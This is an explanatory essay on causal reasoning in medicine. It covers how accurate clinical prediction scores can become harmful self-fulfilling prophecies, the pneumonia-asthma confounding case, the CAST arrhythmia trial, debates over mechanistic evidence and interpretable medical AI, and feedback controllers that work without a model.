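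Meanwhile, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.73. Under the old policy, 120 patients survive and 80 die, which makes 9,600 pairs of a survivor and a patient who died. The score ranks the survivor higher in the 70 × 50 = 3,500 pairs where the survivor had a slow tumour and the other patient a fast one. In another 70 × 30 + 50 × 50 = 4,600 pairs, both patients had the same kind of tumour, and these ties count half. The AUC is (3,500 + 2,300) / 9,600 = 0.60. Under the new policy, 95 patients survive and 105 die, which makes 9,975 pairs. The score ranks 70 × 75 = 5,250 of them correctly and ties on 70 × 30 + 25 × 75 = 3,975, so the AUC is (5,250 + 1,987.5) / 9,975 = 0.73.

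For a score with only two values, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors whom the score placed in the better group and the share of deaths it placed in the worse group. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* uses this shortcut in its proofs. Under the new policy, the AUC is (70/95 + 75/105) / 2, which is again 0.73.

If the hospital wanted to spare half its patients the side effects, it should have stopped treating the slow tumours. Then 65 + 50 = 115 patients would have survived, a loss of 5 instead of 25. But the score's AUC would have fallen to 0.58, so anyone choosing between the two policies by AUC would have picked the one with 20 more deaths.

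### What a change in AUC means

The paper's general argument concerns a treatment T that a patient either gets or doesn't, an outcome Y that either happens or doesn't, and one feature X with two values, such as slow and fast. Y₁ is the outcome if doctors treat the patient and Y₀ is the outcome if they don't, so P(Y₁ = 1 | X = x) equals P(Y = 1 | do(T = 1), X = x). The score f(x) is the predicted probability that Y = 1, and doctors treat a patient when it exceeds a threshold λ. They are therefore treating the patients with the best outlook if Y = 1 is a good outcome, such as survival, and those at highest risk if it is a bad one, such as a heart attack.

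The paper calls a score and its threshold self-fulfilling if the score's AUC is at least as high after doctors start using it as it was before. It calls a score harmful to a group if that group's outcomes are worse than under the old policy. These definitions are separate, and the question is when a score meets both.

The argument assumes that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, that they now treat exactly one of the two groups, and that the share of patients in each group stays the same. It also assumes that neither outcome is certain in either group. It follows that the treatment changes for only one group. The AUC rises if the two groups' outcomes move further apart and falls if they move closer together. A rise therefore means either that the group with the better outlook improved or that the group with the worse outlook deteriorated. Knowing the old policy is enough to tell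 which, because it shows whose treatment changed:

| Doctors now treat | Doctors used to treat | Whose treatment changed | If the AUC rose | If the AUC fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the better outlook | Everyone | Worse outlook, lost it | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with the better outlook | No one | Better outlook, gained it | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with the worse outlook | Everyone | Better outlook, lost it | Benefit | Harm |
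| Patients with the worse outlook | No one | Worse outlook, gained it | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy case belongs in the first row. If the treatment helps both groups, taking it away from the patients with the worse outlook always does harm and always raises the AUC, whether or not fast tumours respond better than slow ones. The better response of fast tumours makes the harm larger and means the hospital could have cut back on radiotherapy with far fewer deaths.

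A score that performed very well on the original data is as likely to do harm as one that performed poorly. In simulations of treatments that help on average, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1, and harm could occur even when the treatment didn't work very differently in the two groups. The paper also notes that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI mostly concerns predictive performance.

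Relying on the AUC can also lead hospitals to abandon a useful score. Suppose the hospital had treated no one and then used the score to start treating fast tumours, as in the last row. With the same survival rates, overall survival would rise from 45 to 57.5 per cent, while the AUC would fall from 0.70 to 0.58. The paper raises the possibility that low AUCs in outside evaluations, such as that of the Epic sepsis model, partly reflect successful treatment.

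The table is for checking afterwards whether a score did harm, and the paper doesn't recommend it for testing new scores. It works only if nothing else changed at the same time. For example, a new drug that mainly helps one of the groups would also change the AUC.

### Calibration before and after

Calibration is more informative than the AUC here. Suppose the score was calibrated on the old data, so that f(x) is exactly the rate at which Y = 1 occurred in group x under the old policy. Write π₀(x) for the old policy and π_f(x) for the new one, with 1 for treatment and 0 for none. The change in the outcome rate for group x is

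(π_f(x) − π₀(x)) × (P(Y₁ = 1 | X = x) − P(Y₀ = 1 | X = x))

For fast tumours this product is (0 − 1) × (0.50 − 0.25) = −0.25. The score still predicts 50 per cent survival, but only 25 per cent survive. The score stays calibrated only if the product is zero in both groups, which means that in each group either the treatment did not change or it has no effect on the outcome. So if a score is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, the outcome rate in each group has not changed.

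So a hospital that checked calibration separately for fast tumours would have noticed that something was wrong. Because the score's predictions were the old survival rates, the hospital could also have seen that the change was for the worse. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other things that changed in between may have affected the result. According to the paper, researchers check calibration much less often than discrimination.

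A score that stays calibrated can still be useful for deciding on treatment, contrary to the paper's conclusion, because the predicted outcome is seldom the only thing that matters. In the paper's own version of the example, radiotherapy does nothing for the survival of patients with slow tumours. A hospital could use the score to stop treating them, which would spare half the patients pointless side effects and leave the score perfectly calibrated. The theorem shows only that such a score's usefulness is limited to what Kleinberg and colleagues call umbrella decisions, where the action doesn't change the predicted outcome.

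### Where the simple case stops

Real policies rarely treat everyone or no one. Suppose doctors used to treat a random half of each group and now treat all the slow tumours and none of the fast ones. Survival rises from 67.5 to 70 per cent for slow tumours and falls from 37.5 to 25 per cent for fast ones. The AUC goes up because the two survival rates are further apart, but it doesn't measure whether one group's gain outweighs the other's loss. In this example the loss is larger, but with other numbers the gain could be larger.

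Most scores also combine many features, some of them continuous, and doctors don't always follow them. Patients with the same score may respond to treatment in opposite ways. If a treatment saves as many of them as it kills, withdrawing it leaves the score calibrated even though it changes which patients survive. The paper leaves these cases to later work. Its main point still stands, since a warning against trusting the AUC in the simplest case gives no reason to trust it in harder ones. But because of these cases, nobody should apply the table to an ordinary hospital score without checking the assumptions.

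Another complication is that hospitals retrain their scores. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10 per cent predicted chance of survival. In ECMO, a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The score gives 9 per cent for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO and they die. When the hospital retrains the score on these deaths, the prediction drops to zero. Even if ECMO has since improved, the hospital will never find out whether it would now save such patients.

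Retraining can also go wrong when treatment succeeds. In another of their examples, a score predicts that a patient with sepsis will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure does not drop. The prediction then looks like a false alarm. If the hospital retrains the score on enough such patients without allowing for the treatment, the score will stop flagging the people its warnings helped.

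It can be impossible to tell whether a prediction about a single patient was right. In *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, Mertens (2024) considers a coma patient whose brain tests point to a poor outcome. Doctors withdraw life support because of the prediction, and the patient dies. The patient might have died anyway or might have recovered, but the prediction comes true in both cases, so a mistake would go unnoticed. The radiotherapy hospital can compare outcomes with its records from the years when it treated everyone, but a unit that has always withdrawn life support after a certain test result has no such records.

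### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large American research project tried to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. As part of it, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight ways of predicting which patients would die. They had data on 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals, about 11 per cent of whom died. They built the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the rest. For each model, they selected the patients with the best predicted chance of survival and measured the error rate, which was the share of those patients who had died. This rate was below 1.5 per cent when the models selected roughly the safest 30 per cent of patients. For selections up to the safest 60 per cent, the models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

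But every patient in the data was in hospital, so the results showed how many apparently low-risk patients die with hospital care, but not how many would die at home. Cooper and colleagues wrote that anyone who wanted to use such predictions should validate them carefully, preferably in randomised trials. Rich Caruana, one of those colleagues, later published an account of the project with other colleagues, which showed that this was good advice.

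One of the project's methods produced rules that people could read. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that one rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died. If doctors had used the rule to decide whom to send home, asthmatic patients would have lost the care that kept their risk low.

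*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) more cautiously says that earlier and more intensive care could be the reason. That wording seems better because none of the 46 medical variables in the dataset describes treatment, so no model fitted to them, however flexible, could have separated the effect of asthma from the effect of intensive care.

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the patient's features into a probability. The researchers still judged the networks too risky to try on patients. They knew ways to correct the asthma problem in a network, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients. But they couldn't see what the networks had learned, so they didn't know what else might need correcting. Perhaps pregnant women also received especially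 intensive care, and a network would have recommended sending them home. Logistic regression had picked up the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it.

Choosing a readable model doesn't always mean giving up accuracy. Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients with a model of the form

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

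where each fⱼ is a curve showing how one feature changes the risk and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. Doctors can look at the curves one at a time. The model had an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.843. It showed the asthma pattern again, and it also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The project had not noticed these two patterns in the 1990s, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same explanation.

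The researchers found the problem because they could read a model, but they could not get the right answer from it. A doctor considering whether to send an asthmatic patient home needs to compare P(death | do(home), asthma) with P(death | do(hospital), asthma). Setting the weight on asthma to zero assumes that asthmatic patients face the same risk as similar patients without asthma. Making the weight positive is closer to what doctors believe, but somebody has to guess how large it should be. *Interpretability, Then What?* calls removing the asthma effect a conservative edit for this reason.

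A better understanding of asthma would not have shown how many more of these patients would die if they were sent home, either. General medical knowledge made the rule look suspicious, and knowing how inflammation narrows the airways suggests that sending them home is dangerous, but neither is enough to calculate the number of extra deaths. A trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital could have measured it without any biology, although with asthmatic patients it would probably have been unethical.

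Whether the original model is wrong depends on who is using it. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) describes it as good for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, and asthmatic patients do die less often under that care.

### Finding treatment thresholds in death rates

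Researchers can use this kind of confounding to learn how doctors treat patients. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same pneumonia data and found that the odds of death were 20 per cent lower for patients with a history of asthma, 18 per cent lower for those with chronic lung disease and more than 30 per cent lower for those with a history of chest pain. The pattern did not depend on the type of model.

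They then looked for sudden changes in risk. As kidneys fail, waste products such as urea and creatinine build up in the blood, and the risk of death without treatment should rise smoothly. In the data, the risk instead rose quickly as blood urea nitrogen went from 30 to 40 milligrams per decilitre, then stayed flat up to 80. Patients with creatinine above 5 were more likely to survive, although a level that high indicates advanced kidney disease. This is probably because doctors start treating more aggressively when a test result passes a round number.

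Suppose a treatment would help anyone with a level above 3, but doctors give it only above 5. The risk climbs between 3 and 5 and drops suddenly at 5. If doctors follow the threshold only loosely, the drop is gradual. To search for such drops automatically, Lengerich and colleagues fitted a curve that can contain jumps. They then replaced each jump with a short straight line and checked how much worse the new curve fitted the deaths.

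Since the pneumonia data didn't include treatments, Lengerich and colleagues tested the explanation on intensive care records from another hospital. In the latest set, covering 76,540 hospitalisations, the risk of death was highest for patients with creatinine between 3 and 5 and fell sharply above that. The use of continuous dialysis jumped at 3 and again at 6. This fits the explanation well, and they suggest that giving such care to more patients with lower creatinine levels might save some of them.

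That is a good idea for a trial, but the curve alone doesn't show that it would work. Dialysis has its own risks and may help less when the kidneys are working better. The most informative comparison is between patients just above and just below a threshold. If they are alike in everything except treatment, the drop estimates the effect of treatment at that level, but not far below it. Lengerich and colleagues say that prospective studies are needed to establish causes and that some jumps may only reflect sparse data.

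### Predicting under a stated treatment

One remedy is prediction under intervention, which means estimating P(Y = 1 | do(T = t), X = x) for each treatment the patient could have. For the radiotherapy patients, a model of this kind would give survival rates of 50 per cent with radiotherapy and 25 per cent without it for a fast tumour, and 70 and 65 per cent for a slow one. The doctor can then see that radiotherapy adds 25 percentage points in one case and 5 in the other. Neither doctor nor patient needs to know why fast tumours respond better to use these figures. Patients can decide for themselves whether the gain is worth the side effects, and two patients with the same figures may reasonably choose differently.

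The data are hard to get. Randomised trials are ideal because chance decides who gets the treatment, but most are too small to estimate its effect separately for many kinds of patient. Splitting a trial of 800 people by three yes-or-no features leaves about 100 in each of the eight groups, only half of whom had the treatment. Ordinary hospital records cover far more people, but the model has to account for every confounder.

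Van Amsterdam and colleagues illustrate this with the choice between surgery and radiotherapy for early lung cancer. Older patients are less likely to have surgery and tend to die sooner, so the model must include age. A genetic variant that researchers measured only for their study may affect survival, but it can't have influenced the doctors' choice, so it is not a confounder. Researchers can draw such assumptions as a diagram of arrows from causes to effects and use it to work out which variables they need, but the diagram doesn't show whether the assumptions are true.

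For each kind of patient, the records must also include some who received each treatment. The pneumonia data include no patients treated at home, so even a complete list of confounders would not have helped.

*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) reports what happens when the assumed effect of statins, a type of cholesterol-lowering drug, is off by up to 20 per cent. Among men who were already taking statins, a measure of the average gap between predicted and observed risk stayed between 0.021 and 0.026. This is reassuring about the predictions, but it also means that checking calibration would hardly reveal an error of that size in the assumed effect.

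Sometimes a doctor needs to know only a patient's risk without treatment, as in the heart attack example. Researchers can check predictions of this risk against the control group of a trial. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) discusses hospitals that phone patients after discharge to prevent readmission. If the calls work, including the patients who got them makes a readmission score look more or less accurate than it is, depending on whom the calls helped. Using only the control group avoids this bias but discards half the trial's data, so the paper proposes reweighting the treated patients to include them too.

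### Randomising access to the score

A hospital may be able to test a new policy on data from an old trial before anyone uses it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a method that uses only the patients whose randomly assigned treatment matched the policy. Suppose an earlier trial gave radiotherapy to a random half of 200 patients with slow-growing tumours and a random half of 200 with fast-growing ones. The policy of treating only slow tumours matches the 100 treated patients with slow tumours, of whom 70 survived, and the 100 untreated patients with fast ones, of whom 25 survived. The survival rate under that policy is therefore 95 out of 200, or 47.5 per cent. The same calculation gives 57.5 per cent for treating only fast tumours and 60 per cent for treating everyone. The hospital could have learned this without withholding radiotherapy from any new patients, provided the trial had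 recorded how fast the tumours were growing.

Such a calculation leaves out how doctors will behave. They may ignore the score or follow it for only some patients. The most direct test is a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign groups of clinicians to have access to the score or not, then compare their patients' outcomes. Randomising groups is better than randomising patients because a doctor who has learned from the score on one patient may treat the next one differently even without it.

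These trials are expensive, partly because they need more patients than ordinary trials. Patients of the same doctors tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient adds less information. The number of patients must be multiplied by about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients in each group and ρ measures how similar outcomes are within a group. With 50 patients per group and a ρ of only 0.02, the trial needs almost twice as many people. Balcarcel and colleagues add that planning and running a trial can take years, by which time the patients and treatments may have changed enough to make the score out of date. The result may also not apply to other hospitals.

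A cluster trial measures whether access to the score improved outcomes on average. It can't confirm a prediction of how radiotherapy would affect a particular kind of patient, because doctors in the trial still choose who gets radiotherapy, for reasons that may also affect outcomes. Testing that prediction requires a trial that randomises radiotherapy.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues think that where a cluster trial is cheap, it may be enough to build an ordinary risk score and test it in one. Where a trial would be expensive, impractical or unethical, they prefer a model that predicts outcomes under each treatment. This advice is sensible, but they also expect many accurate scores to fail in cluster trials. If data from an old treatment trial are available, it makes sense to try the policy on them first, even when a cluster trial would be cheap, because testing a bad policy could harm patients.

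## Choosing an intervention whose workings are unknown

People have often learned that a treatment works long before they knew how. In 1846, about 11 per cent of the women who gave birth in the First Clinic of Vienna's general hospital died, mostly of puerperal fever, an infection that follows childbirth. In the Second Clinic, under 3 per cent died. Medical students trained in the First Clinic and midwives in the Second, and only the students dissected corpses. Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in the First Clinic, concluded that the students were carrying something from the dissecting room on their hands, and in May 1847 he made them wash in a chlorine solution. In 1848, the first full year of washing, about 1.3 per cent of the women died in each clinic.

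The comparison was better evidence than most at the time because the hospital assigned women to clinics by the day they arrived. Semmelweis chose the treatment based on a partly correct idea of the mechanism. He was right that hands carried the disease, but he thought the cause was decaying matter, and he picked chlorine because it removed the smell. The treatment worked because chlorine also killed the bacteria, which he knew nothing about.

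Doctors have long used many other drugs without knowing how they work. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane didn't explain how it relieves pain until 1971. Surgeons have used ether since 1846, yet *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (Howick, 2011) still listed general anaesthesia among the treatments whose mechanism nobody understood well. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium to steady patients' moods since John Cade's first report in 1949, and they still aren't sure why it works. In 2012, Elisabet Gregori-Puigjané, Brian Shoichet and colleagues estimated that up to 18 per cent of approved drugs lack a well-defined mechanism. Any such estimate depends on how much detail counts as a mechanism. For example, pharmacologists know several enzymes that lithium acts on, but not which one matters for mood.

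### Why random assignment works

Researchers can measure what a treatment does without any theory of how it does it, provided they decide by chance who gets it. As before, Y₁ and Y₀ are a patient's outcomes with and without the treatment, and T is 1 for the patients who get it and 0 for the rest. Nobody can observe both outcomes in one patient. But if a coin toss sets T, then T has nothing to do with how ill the patient is, or with anything else that affects Y₁ and Y₀. Writing E for an average over patients,

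E(Y | T = 1) − E(Y | T = 0) = E(Y₁ | T = 1) − E(Y₀ | T = 0) = E(Y₁) − E(Y₀)

The first step only restates what Y₁ and Y₀ mean. The second follows from the coin toss and fails when doctors choose who gets the treatment. Together they let researchers get the average causal effect, on the right side, from outcomes they can count, on the left. The argument assumes that researchers follow up everyone and that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. If some patients don't take what the coin toss gave them, the trial measures the effect of being offered the treatment. Chance can also leave the two groups unequal, but by an amount that shrinks as the trial grows and that statisticians can calculate.

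Hormone replacement therapy shows what can go wrong without random assignment. A 1987 study of women's records found lower death rates among the 2,656 who took oestrogen than among the 3,437 who didn't. There was also a plausible mechanism, in which oestrogen lowers fats in the blood, widens the vessels and makes clots less likely. Doctors prescribed the therapy widely, but in 2002 a large randomised trial found more heart disease, stroke and breast cancer among the women who took the hormones. Howick points out that in the earlier studies, women who didn't take hormones were also more likely to be murdered. The hormones were hardly likely to prevent murder, so the two groups must have differed in other ways. Some researchers now think the hormones do protect women in their fifties and that the trial included too many older women. Even if they are right, the older women were better off without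 the treatment.

### Drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats

After a heart attack, many people have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and people with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs available in the 1980s, encainide and flecainide, suppressed these beats very well. The reasoning, as *Reactive oxygen species-targeted therapeutic interventions for atrial fibrillation* summarises it, was that suppressing the beats should therefore prevent deaths. By the spring of 1989 more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the drugs, according to manufacturers' estimates that Maloney (1989) cites in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

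The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this reasoning. Enrolment began in June 1987 at 27 centres (Veeva, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*). *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) lists the entry criteria as a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and at least six extra beats an hour. Doctors first gave each patient the drugs openly, looking for one that suppressed the extra beats. Only patients who responded were then randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which they were getting.

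In April 1989 the trial's safety board found that 56 of 730 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped giving both drugs. Journal Watch (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, after an average of ten months. That is 8.3 per cent against 3.5 per cent, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The difference of 4.8 percentage points has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems killed 17 and 5 respectively, and all other causes killed 3 and 5.

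It is worth being precise about which step in the reasoning failed. Extra beats really do go with sudden death. The drugs really did suppress them, and the trial had made sure of that by admitting only patients in whom they did. What failed was the inference that suppressing the beats would therefore save lives. One possibility is that extra beats, like the barometer's needle, are only a sign of trouble, in this case a damaged heart. But then suppressing them should have changed nothing, and these drugs more than doubled the deaths. They must have harmed patients by some other route. Roughly speaking,

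total effect = effect through extra beats + effect through all other routes

and doctors had reasoned about the first term while the trial measured the sum. Maloney notes that beta blockers, another kind of heart drug, improve survival after a heart attack for reasons apparently unrelated to extra beats. So counting extra beats was a bad way to choose a drug in both directions.

The investigators stopped the drugs without knowing why they killed. A partial explanation came later. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* reports that the drugs multiplied the risk of death by 8.7 in patients who had had a non-Q-wave heart attack, but by only 1.7 in those who had had a Q-wave attack. This suggests that the danger comes from combining the drug with a fresh shortage of blood to the heart, rather than from the scar of the old attack. Experiments on dogs also suggest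 this. According to *Narrow therapeutic index drugs*, flecainide caused dangerous rhythms in dogs with a fresh shortage of blood at concentrations that are normal in treated patients, but in dogs with healed heart attacks it did so only at concentrations about 20 times higher. Such an explanation matters most for deciding which other heart patients should avoid the drugs, because CAST included only one type of patient.

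The CAST investigators kept testing a third drug, moricizine, which had shown no significant difference by April 1989. Maloney warned at the time that a difference might yet appear, and it did. The investigators stopped that drug too in August 1991. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine had died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients not taking it.

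Howick repeats an estimate that drugs of this kind killed more people every year than died in action in the entire Vietnam War. That seems too high, at least for encainide and flecainide. Even if all 200,000 people taking them had faced the same extra risk as the patients in CAST, which is unlikely, there would have been about 10,000 extra deaths in ten months, compared with more than 40,000 Americans who died in action in Vietnam.

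### Who benefits

A trial measures an average effect, and the same average can result from very different effects on individual patients. CAST's death rates would be the same if the drugs killed 4.8 per cent of patients and saved nobody, if they killed 8.3 per cent and saved the 3.5 per cent who would have died on placebo, or if the truth were anywhere in between. A larger trial of the same design would estimate the average more precisely but couldn't distinguish these cases, because each patient would still get only the drug or the placebo.

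This didn't matter for the decision doctors faced in 1989, since the drugs did more harm than good either way. It would matter a great deal if somebody could pick out the 3.5 per cent in advance. Researchers can look for such patients by comparing average effects in different groups, as they did with the two types of heart attack. But they have to know which groups to compare, and with enough comparisons some will look striking by chance. A good guess about the mechanism helps because it leaves fewer comparisons worth making.

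### Whether a cause needs a mechanism

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that trials alone cannot establish a cause in medicine. They said researchers need both evidence that the cause makes a difference to the effect and evidence of a mechanism linking the two. This view, known as the Russo-Williamson thesis, conflicts with evidence-based medicine, a movement whose rankings of evidence put trials at the top and either put reasoning about mechanisms near the bottom or leave it out.

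Part of their case was historical. Doctors rejected Semmelweis's results until the germ theory of disease could explain them, didn't fully accept that smoking causes lung cancer until they had a mechanism, and laughed at the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Howick thinks these stories show the opposite. He is surely right about Semmelweis, because women went on dying of puerperal fever for years while doctors waited for an explanation they didn't need.

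The other part was theoretical. Things can occur together without one causing the other, as storks and births do in the countryside, and Russo and Williamson say that a correlation with no plausible mechanism behind it is probably not causal. Howick answers that demanding a mechanism has done little to prevent such mistakes. Doctors who bled their patients relied on a mechanism, the theory of the four humours, and had also seen patients recover. Hormone replacement therapy had both kinds of support too. In his view, a single good trial is worth more than any amount of weak evidence of different kinds.

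A 2001 trial poses a harder problem for Howick. A researcher randomly divided 3,393 patients who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996 into two groups, and in July 2000 had somebody pray for one group. Patients in that group had had shorter hospital stays and shorter fevers, years before the prayer. Howick dismisses the result without mentioning mechanisms, because deaths didn't differ significantly, the researcher may have chosen the other outcomes after seeing them, and the differences were tiny.

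These are fair criticisms, but most people would reject the result before reading that far. Suppose a useless treatment has a 1 in 100 chance of producing a result this good and an effective one has an 80 in 100 chance. The result multiplies the odds that the treatment works by 80. A new drug that started with a 1 in 10 chance of working now has about a 90 per cent chance. If the chance that prayer can change the past started at one in a million, it is now about 1 in 12,500. How good a trial has to be before people should believe it therefore depends partly on what they know about mechanisms, in this case that causes don't come after their effects. Mechanisms matter in judging evidence, though much less than Russo and Williamson claimed.

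Williamson said that Howick had misunderstood the thesis, which requires evidence that some mechanism exists. A trial can provide this evidence, because if it is good enough to rule out chance, bias and confounding, the treatment must be causing the difference, presumably through some mechanism. Howick replied that in that case evidence of a difference is enough after all. They no longer disagree about lithium, since neither requires a psychiatrist to know how it works. In *Mechanistic evidence*, Illari (2011) finds the thesis ambiguous in several ways and defends only its weaker versions.

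Howick objects to reasoning from mechanisms when people know too few of the links, as he thinks they usually do, and he adds that bodies respond unpredictably. He cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat. But he accepts the reasoning where there are no obvious gaps. For example, a large goitre, which is a swelling of the thyroid gland, can press on the windpipe. Radiotherapy was known to shrink goitres and to be generally safe, and removing an obstruction makes breathing easier. Researchers ran a trial anyway and found that the patients did breathe better, but Howick doubts that the trial was justified. The goitre case also relied on clinical studies, for the shrinking and the side effects, but unlike CAST it left only a step of simple mechanics to reasoning.

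### London's argument about medical AI

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London cited aspirin and lithium to defend medical AI systems whose workings nobody can follow. He argued that medical theories are often less reliable than tests of whether a treatment works. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed that smaller operations worked as well. London concluded that doctors should ask first how accurate an AI tool is and how well it has been tested. He called a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models "a lethal prejudice", because choosing such a model leads to more deaths unless it brings some other benefit.

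The comparison with lithium is weaker than it looks, because psychiatrists have tested what happens to patients who take lithium, even though its mechanism is unknown. An accuracy score for an opaque AI tool measures only how often the tool is right, and the radiotherapy example showed that accurate predictions can lead to more deaths once doctors act on them. Comparable evidence for the tool would require a trial of what happens to patients whose doctors use it. London may well agree, since he also asks for careful testing of an intervention's practical merits.

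Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard make a related objection in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. A diagnosis helps a patient only through what doctors do with it, and experts tend to stop using an algorithm after they see it make a mistake, particularly if they can't tell how it works. Suppose an opaque tool is right 95 per cent of the time and doctors follow it in 60 per cent of cases, while an interpretable one is right 92 per cent of the time and doctors follow it in 90 per cent. In the remaining cases they rely on their own judgment, which is right 80 per cent of the time. If doctors are no better than chance at choosing when to follow a tool, they will be right in 89 per cent of cases with the opaque tool and about 91 per cent with the interpretable one.

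Those numbers are invented, and Hatherley and colleagues don't show how often a less accurate tool would do better in practice. They claim only that it can, which is enough to reject a rule of always choosing the more accurate tool. They also doubt that adding explanations to an opaque tool afterwards will help much. If the tool highlights part of a breast scan, a doctor who disagrees with the diagnosis learns which part it was based on but has little reason to change their mind. An interpretable tool may also be just as accurate, as with the pneumonia model. Where it isn't, the sensible course is to try both tools in a trial and compare patients' outcomes, which avoids having to decide first how much explanations are worth.

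### Finding drugs to test

ChristianKl argued against spending so much on studying pathways because about nine in ten new drugs fail. Even of those that reach the last phase of trials, about half fail there. If people understood the pathways as well as they think they do, most of these drugs should have worked.

The same figures can support the opposite conclusion. Suppose that one molecule in 100,000 would pass its trials if companies picked molecules at random, and one in ten passes when they pick by pathway. Reasoning about pathways is then 10,000 times better than chance, and companies would find almost nothing without it, because they can't run 100,000 trials. But if chemists who simply try variations on existing drugs succeed one time in five, pathway reasoning is the worse method, even though its failure rate is still nine in ten. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the success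 rate and cost of some other way of choosing candidates.

A drug's failure also doesn't settle whether the theory behind it is wrong. For many years, drugs meant to clear the protein amyloid from the brain did nothing for people with Alzheimer's disease. Either amyloid didn't matter much, or the drugs weren't clearing it well enough or early enough. A few amyloid drugs have since slowed the disease modestly, which suggests that the second explanation holds for some of the earlier failures.

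Sildenafil is the sort of case ChristianKl had in mind. Howick recounts that it did little for high blood pressure in its first trials but had a marked effect on erections, and it went on sale as Viagra. By observing patients closely, researchers found a use that reasoning hadn't suggested. But sildenafil reached trials because chemists had set out to block a particular enzyme.

### Controlling something without a model of it

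In a trial, researchers set a treatment and wait for the result. When results come quickly, one can keep adjusting the intervention instead. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above 21 keeps a room comfortable in varied weather, though nothing in it represents the weather, the walls or the heater. Richard Kennaway used this example in an earlier LessWrong post to argue that control doesn't require a model. That seems to conflict with his claim, in the later thread about birds and cars, that anyone who intervenes needs a causal model.

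Smoother controllers work in proportion to the error. If p is the temperature the controller senses and r the temperature somebody has set, the rule is

output = c × (r − p)

where c is a constant. Suppose the output changes the temperature at a rate of k times the output, and that something else, such as heat escaping through the windows, changes it at a rate d. Then

dp/dt = kc(r − p) + d

The sign of k shows which way the output pushes. If kc is positive and d is zero, the error shrinks in proportion to e^(−kct), where t is time. With kc at 0.5 per hour, a room that starts 1 degree too cold is 0.14 degrees too cold after four hours. If the controller is wired backwards, so that it cools the room when the room is cold, kc is −0.5 and the error grows to 7.4 degrees after four hours. It keeps growing until the machinery reaches its limit.

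If heat escapes steadily at 1 degree an hour, the proportional rule never quite succeeds. The temperature settles where the heating balances the loss, which is d/(kc) away from the target, or 2 degrees too cold. A proportional-integral controller corrects this by adding up past errors:

output = c × (r − p) + q × ∫(r − p) dt

While the room is too cold, the integral and the output keep growing. The output can settle only when the error is zero. At that point the heating exactly replaces the escaping heat, although nothing has measured the loss. In this simple system, any c and q work if both have the same sign as k, so the designer needs to know little more than whether the heater's output raises or lowers the temperature.

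Control is harder when the temperature takes time to respond, because a strong controller overshoots, as people do when they turn a shower tap too far before the hot water arrives. With the proportional rule, the error dies away only if kc times the delay is below π/2, so if kc is 0.5 per hour, the delay must be less than about three hours. The designer then has to know roughly how strong and how fast the heater is, but still doesn't need to know how it works.

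In the discussion of *Without models*, readers objected that the thermostat's designer must have had a model. Kennaway agreed but said the model stays with the designer, and that nobody needs to know what the designer was thinking to see how the finished thermostat works. Others proposed that anything carrying information about its surroundings contains a model of them. Kennaway rejected this definition because a thermometer carries the same information about the temperature as a thermostat and controls nothing. By a model he meant something whose parts relate to each other as the parts of the modelled thing do. This also removes most of the conflict with his later remark. The person who wires up a heater has to know which way it moves the temperature, and that is causal knowledge, even though it amounts to a single plus or minus sign.

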